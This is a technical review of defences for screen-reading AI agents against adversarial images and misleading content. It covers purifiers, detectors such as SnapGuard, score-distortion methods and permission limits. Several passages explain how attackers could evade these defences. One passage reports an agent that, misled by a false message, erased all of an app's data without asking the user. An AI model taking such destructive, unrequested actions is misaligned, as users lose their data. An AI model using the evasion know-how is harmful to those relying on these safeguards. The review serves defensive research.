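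Random cropping and resizing creates a problem for a GUI agent that it doesn't create for a classifier, because the agent has to click in the right place. If the software crops 20 pixels from the left and shrinks the rest to 90%, a button at x = 353 appears at x = 300. The software can convert the click back if it keeps a record of the random choices, but it can't recover a button that the crop removed or small text that the shrinking made unreadable.

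### Redrawing the screenshot

A diffusion purifier adds random noise to an image, which drowns out the perturbation, and then uses a generative model to remove the noise and redraw what the picture probably showed. Most purifiers were designed for small photographs of a fixed size.

Shrinking an image before purifying it can make text harder for an agent to read. Lin and colleagues found that when they shrank photographs to 256 by 256 pixels for the purifier, as one published method does, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on questions about text fell by 35.7 percentage points, even without an attack. The loss was only 4.0 points when the purifier worked on overlapping tiles at full resolution.

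A further test used a shop page with five products, on which the attacker controlled the picture of one wrong product. The perturbations could change each colour value by up to 64 levels, which is clearly visible, but people could still recognise the products. Some perturbations were hardened, meaning they were optimised to survive compression, rescaling, noise and blur. The hardened perturbations alone made the undefended agent choose the attacker's product on 37 of 60 pages.

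| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages, in points | Correct choices under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion purifier, in tiles | 3.0 | 85.0% |
| JPEG at quality 10 | 7.5 | 68.3% |
| Best simple transformation with no more loss than the purifier | at most 3.0 | 40.0% |

Comparing defences that impair normal use equally is a good idea, because almost any defence looks strong if it is allowed to damage the image enough. The purifier's advantage is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 60 pages. Some purifiers also estimate where the perturbation is or how strong it is, but on these pages that worked no better than using a fixed amount of noise.

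The purifier also slows the agent down. It took about a second for each random version of a shop page, and the result used four versions, so an agent would wait roughly four seconds per screenshot. For text-heavy photographs, keeping the loss to 4.0 points took 20 versions at 1.4 seconds each.

The 85.0% is for an attacker who knows the agent's model but not the purifier. An attacker who knows both may do better, as happened with an earlier purifier, PixelDefend. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy under attack and dismissed attacking through the purifier as too difficult. Athalye and colleagues did so using BPDA, and accuracy fell to 9%.

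### Telling hidden gradients from real robustness

A defence that only blocks the gradient does not remove the adversarial images. An attacker can still find them by replacing the blocked step with an approximation, by querying the system, or by generating them on an undefended copy of the model. Testing such a defence only with ordinary PGD reveals little about the model's robustness, because PGD can fail for lack of a usable gradient even when adversarial images exist.

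Some signs of this appear in the test results. More steps should help an attacker, so if a single large step works better than many small ones, the gradient is pointing the search in the wrong direction. Larger changes should also help, and if the success rate stays flat as the size bound grows, the attack is failing for some reason other than the model's strength. Lin and colleagues include a check of this kind in their evaluation, and they also run the attack for three times as many steps to see whether it had stopped improving.

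Hiding gradients can even reduce real robustness. Athalye and colleagues found that adversarial training gave about 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and they saw no sign that it obscured the gradient. Other researchers combined it with thermometer encoding, one of the defences that BPDA later broke, and reported 80%. Their own results included a warning sign, because images made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, lower than their full-access attack did. BPDA reduced it to 30%. The combination was weaker than adversarial training alone because the encoding had weakened the attacks that the model trained on.

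How researchers combine results from several attacks also affects how strong a defence appears. Suppose two attacks each fool an agent on 50 of 100 screenshots, and 30 of those screenshots are the same. Reporting either attack alone gives a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both on each screenshot succeeds on 70. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend taking the strongest attack for each image before averaging. They also object to limits on the attacker's computing time, because slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make the model more robust.

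For an agent with a screen parser, a fair adaptive test would have to include an attack that holds the parser's output fixed.

### Comparing two readings of the screen

An agent can also check one source of information against another. If OCR reads a button as "Cancel" but the accessibility tree lists it as "Delete account", the agent could stop and ask the user before clicking. An attacker who controls only an image would then have to fool OCR without creating a mismatch.

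Ordinary OCR errors limit how much of the screen such a check can cover. If OCR reads each label correctly 98% of the time and a screen has 60 labels, about 70% of screens will contain at least one false mismatch. Checking only the element the agent is about to click reduces the chance of a false mismatch to 2%.

Comparing the screenshot with the phone's structured description of the screen fails as a defence if the attacker can change both, which takes no special access on a phone. *Hijacking JARVIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated attackers who change only what an ordinary seller or user of an app can, such as a product description or a post. Its software altered the screenshot and the structured description together, so the two always agreed.

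Having both the screenshot and the structured description didn't help the models notice misleading content. GPT-4o followed it in 29.2% of cases with only the structured description, 42.3% with only the screenshot and 44.2% with both. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 16.3%, 21.8% and 23.2%. The researchers suggest that the second source seems to confirm the first. Liao and colleagues, who tested planted instructions, found instead that adding the tree to a screenshot usually made the attack less successful. The software in both studies gave the models the two sources without explicitly comparing them.

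Comparing the output of two screen parsers would expose many perturbations made for one OCR network, because the second network will often still read the original word. It would miss a visible fake label, which both parsers would read the same way. It would also miss malicious image patches, which leave the parsers' output unchanged. The comparison would raise some false alarms too, since each parser probably misses some elements that the other finds.

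The second source can become a target in its own right, as GPT-4o did when Wu and colleagues used it to check captions.

### Training models on misleading screens

Liu and colleagues also tried to teach a model to ignore misleading content. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four-fifths of their 840 phone tasks, once with ordinary screens and once with attacked screens and the correct answers. The table gives results on the remaining tasks, in percent:

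| Version of the model | Correct, ordinary screens | Correct, attacked screens | Followed the misleading content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.3 | 23.0 | 27.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.5 | 24.9 | 46.4 |
| Fine-tuning on attacked screens | 50.8 | 30.0 | 33.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model much better at its tasks, but almost all of that improvement disappeared under attack. Training on attacked screens recovered a little of the improvement without reducing performance on ordinary screens. The model still followed the misleading content in a third of cases, slightly more often than before any fine-tuning.

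The attacks in the test came from the same collection as those in the training data, so an attacker who wrote new messages with this model in mind would probably do better. The experiment also covers only readable text. Adversarial training against faint perturbations is done separately, and in image classifiers it protects mainly against the kind of change the model trained on. It also takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to generate new attacks throughout training.

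### A lightweight detector for screenshots

A detector tries to stop suspicious screenshots from reaching the agent's model, without changing the model itself. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs on an ordinary processor without a large model and looks for two kinds of evidence.

The first is how much the sharpness of the image varies. At each pixel, the software measures how steeply the brightness changes, written $\lVert \nabla x \rVert$. (This is a gradient across the picture, unrelated to the gradient of an attacker's loss.) It then calculates the variance over the whole screenshot:

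$$\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \nabla x \rVert^2\big] - \big(\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \nabla x \rVert\big]\big)^2$$

SnapGuard treats a variance in pixel steepness below 4,450 as suspicious. If 5% of the pixels have a steepness of 200 and the rest have a steepness of 0, the variance is 1,900. If 15% have a steepness of 200, it is 5,100. Du and colleagues' two harmless examples both scored about 17,000, and their two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672.

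The other evidence is text, which the software extracts by running OCR twice, once on the original screenshot and once on a copy in which it has inverted every pixel brighter than 240 out of 255. Suppose a page hides text with a brightness of 238 on a white background of 255. The inversion turns the background into 0 and leaves the text at 238, so a difference of 17 levels becomes 238. The software then uses fixed patterns to search the text from both runs for requests to click or for passwords, invitations to follow links, and attempts to override the user's instructions.

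The inversion helps less with the faintest text. Black letters at 3% opacity, which current models can read, have a brightness of about 247 on a white background of 255. The software inverts both, so the difference stays at 8 levels.

Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on 2,185 malicious and 948 harmless samples. The table compares it with GPT-4o, prompted to look for attacks, and with PromptArmor, which received text that another model had extracted from the images. All figures are the percentage of samples that each detector flagged:

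| Samples | SnapGuard | GPT-4o | PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in injected page elements | 80 | 80 | 39 |
| Pop-ups | 70 | 84 | 0 |
| *WASP*, planted posts | 71 | 92 | 38 |
| *VPI-Bench*, browser agents | 82 | 89 | 76 |
| *VPI-Bench*, computer use agents | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| WebInject, faint perturbation | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Wu and colleagues' perturbed pictures, alone | 75 | 4 | 0 |
| Wu and colleagues' attack, whole screenshots | 13 | 0 | 0 |
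| Harmless pictures | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless screenshots | 14 | 0 | 0 |

On average, SnapGuard detected 66% of the attacks and GPT-4o detected 55%. But GPT-4o did at least as well as SnapGuard on all five attacks that consist of readable content, and it raised no false alarms. SnapGuard's advantage comes entirely from perturbed images. SnapGuard flagged 13% of whole screenshots with Wu and colleagues' attack, about the same share as for harmless screenshots, so it did no better than chance there. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might read the pages better.

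The false alarms would be a serious problem in use. If an agent takes 20 screenshots during a task and each has an independent 14% chance of a false alarm, there is a 95% chance of at least one. Successive screenshots resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but false alarms would still stop many harmless tasks.

Speed is the method's clearest strength. It takes 1.8 seconds per screenshot, nearly all of it for OCR, compared with 14.5 seconds for GPT-4o.

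Du and colleagues removed each part in turn to find out what it contributed:

| Version | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 9% |
| Without the sharpness measure | 49% | 5% |
| Without the inversion | 57% | 8% |
| Llama 3 instead of the fixed patterns | 37% | 18% |

The sharpness measure clearly helps on this collection, but the reason is less clear. The paper's explanation is that malicious content makes a page smoother. But a faint perturbation adds small variations and doesn't obviously remove any. A page with a few words on a plain background also scores low, whether or not it is malicious, so the measure may partly reflect that the attack samples are simpler pages than the harmless ones.

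In the paper's robustness test, SnapGuard keeps working well when random noise is added, but random noise isn't an adaptive attack. A site owner who knew about the sharpness measure could fill the page with detailed pictures, and someone who knew the text patterns could use other words. Until someone tests such attacks, the detection rates apply only to attackers who don't know about the detector.

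### Pop-ups are easier to detect than altered content

A detector's score depends heavily on how conspicuous the attack is. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether phone screenshots contained anything suspicious or misleading. It flagged 98.3% of screens with pop-ups, but only 37.9% of screens where the attack altered text inside the app's normal layout. It also flagged 10.3% of screens with no attack.

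A pop-up looks out of place whatever it contains, but a misleading product description has the same font, colour and position as an honest one, so the detector has to judge its meaning. Doing so from a single screen can be impossible. For example, a message that an app needs repair may be true.

The false alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If one screen in 100 contains altered text, then out of 10,000 screens the detector would flag 38 of the 100 attacked ones and about 1,020 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 28 would be real.

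Altered content written by people misled the seven agents in the study in 28.8% of cases on average. In a small test on 18 tasks, a mixture of messages suggesting different wrong actions misled the agent in 83.3% of cases. The attacks were not adaptive, since the researchers hadn't optimised the wording to avoid the detector.

### Distorting the scores that an attacker receives

Other defences target query attacks that rely on a classifier's probabilities. The defender can falsify those probabilities while keeping the most probable class the same.

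*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes a defence that multiplies the model's raw scores by a new random number for each query. Suppose the scores for the right class and its closest rival are 2 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, a gap of 0.46. The attacker finds a change that moves the scores to 1.9 and 1.1, which would narrow the gap to 0.38 without the defence. But if the defence multiplies the first pair by 0.5 and the second by 3, the attacker sees the gap grow from 0.24 to 0.83 and discards a change that helped.

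On one CIFAR-10 classifier, this lowered Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 59.9% with multipliers between 0.5 and 10, and to 43.1% with multipliers up to 1,000. Accuracy doesn't change, but the probabilities become less trustworthy, which matters to people who use them to decide when to rely on the model.

The adaptive attack repeats each query and averages the answers. In a separate test, repeating each query ten times raised the attack's success rate from 40.5% to 55.5% with the narrow range of multipliers, and from 36.3% to 42.5% with the wide one. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who repeats queries enough times could remove the randomness.

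*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that avoids this weakness by not using randomness. The software calculates which false probabilities would send the attacker furthest in the wrong direction, within a limit on how much they may differ from the real ones. On a vision transformer that classifies photographs, Square Attack's success rate fell from 97.9% to 33.8%, again without any loss of accuracy.

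Their adaptive tests are less convincing. An attack that averages repeated answers succeeded in 24.0% of cases, and one that reverses direction whenever it gets stuck succeeded in 30.1%. Both did worse than the ordinary attack did in the main test. Averaging was bound to waste queries, since this defence always gives the same answer to the same image. Dashtbani and colleagues designed the reversing attack for an older defence, against which it raised the success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%. An attack built for the newer defence might do similarly well.

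Neither method protects a GUI agent that returns only text. Suppose OCR scores "8" slightly above "3" and outputs "Page 8". Multiplying both scores by the same positive number leaves "8" ahead, so the output changes to "Page 3" at the same point in the attack as it would without the defence, when the attacker's perturbation puts "3" ahead. An attacker who compares texts, or measures how far a click has moved, never uses the falsified numbers. Dashtbani and colleagues state this limit.

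Withholding the scores makes attacks slower. According to the same paper, attacks that use only a classifier's final answer typically need thousands of queries, while the best attacks that use its scores need dozens. But the search for decoy icons needs neither scores nor many queries, and an attacker who prepares an image on an open model doesn't have to query the victim's agent.

### Limiting what the agent can do

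The remaining defences are meant to prevent harm even if the agent misreads the screen. They include restricting the agent's permissions, checking each action against the user's request, and asking the user to confirm.

Liu and colleagues give an example of why such limits are needed. A user asked an agent to delete one recipe from an app. The agent saw a false message that the task couldn't be done, concluded that the app was broken, and went into the phone's settings to repair it. There, without asking the user, it erased all the app's data, including every recipe.

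Permissions would have stopped this regardless of what the message said. An agent with access only to the recipe app can't open the phone's settings. A list of approved websites would stop a malicious image patch from making the agent open a page chosen by the attacker, and an account without access to private keys would prevent an agent from copying them. These rules work the same way whether the attacker used a faint perturbation, a decoy or plain text, and the attacker can't get past them by approximating a gradient.

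Checking an action against the request is more flexible but again depends partly on perception. A command to delete a folder names the folder, so ordinary code can compare it with what the user asked for. But to check a click at (340, 55), the system must first identify what is at that position. If the check uses the same screenshot and the same model as the agent, one misleading image can cause both to fail. Taking the information from the operating system or the website's code is safer, although a malicious site owner controls the website's code.

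Liu and colleagues recommend asking for explicit consent before an agent deletes data or uninstalls an app, and Dai and colleagues likewise advise users to authorise critical actions themselves. Liu and colleagues also suggest that developers label interface elements by source, so that an agent can treat a message from the operating system differently from the same words in a stranger's post.

Confirming actions takes up the user's time, and someone who has to approve 30 clicks in a row will probably stop reading the requests. Fixed rules can limit these requests to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to other people. Each request also has to describe the action accurately. If the model writes the description after an attack has misled it, the user may approve a purchase based on a false description.

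In Liao and colleagues' tests, the safety checks in OpenAI's Operator prevented most of the attacks that succeeded without them, though the results don't show how much each kind of check contributed.

Some attacks stay within what the user has allowed. In Seip and Hein's experiment, the user asks for a product, and the agent selects a real one from a trustworthy shop. A list of approved websites permits the visit, and the action matches the request. A spending limit would cap the loss, and a confirmation that shows the product lets the user object. But only a user who compares the product with the alternatives would notice that the agent had ignored a better one.
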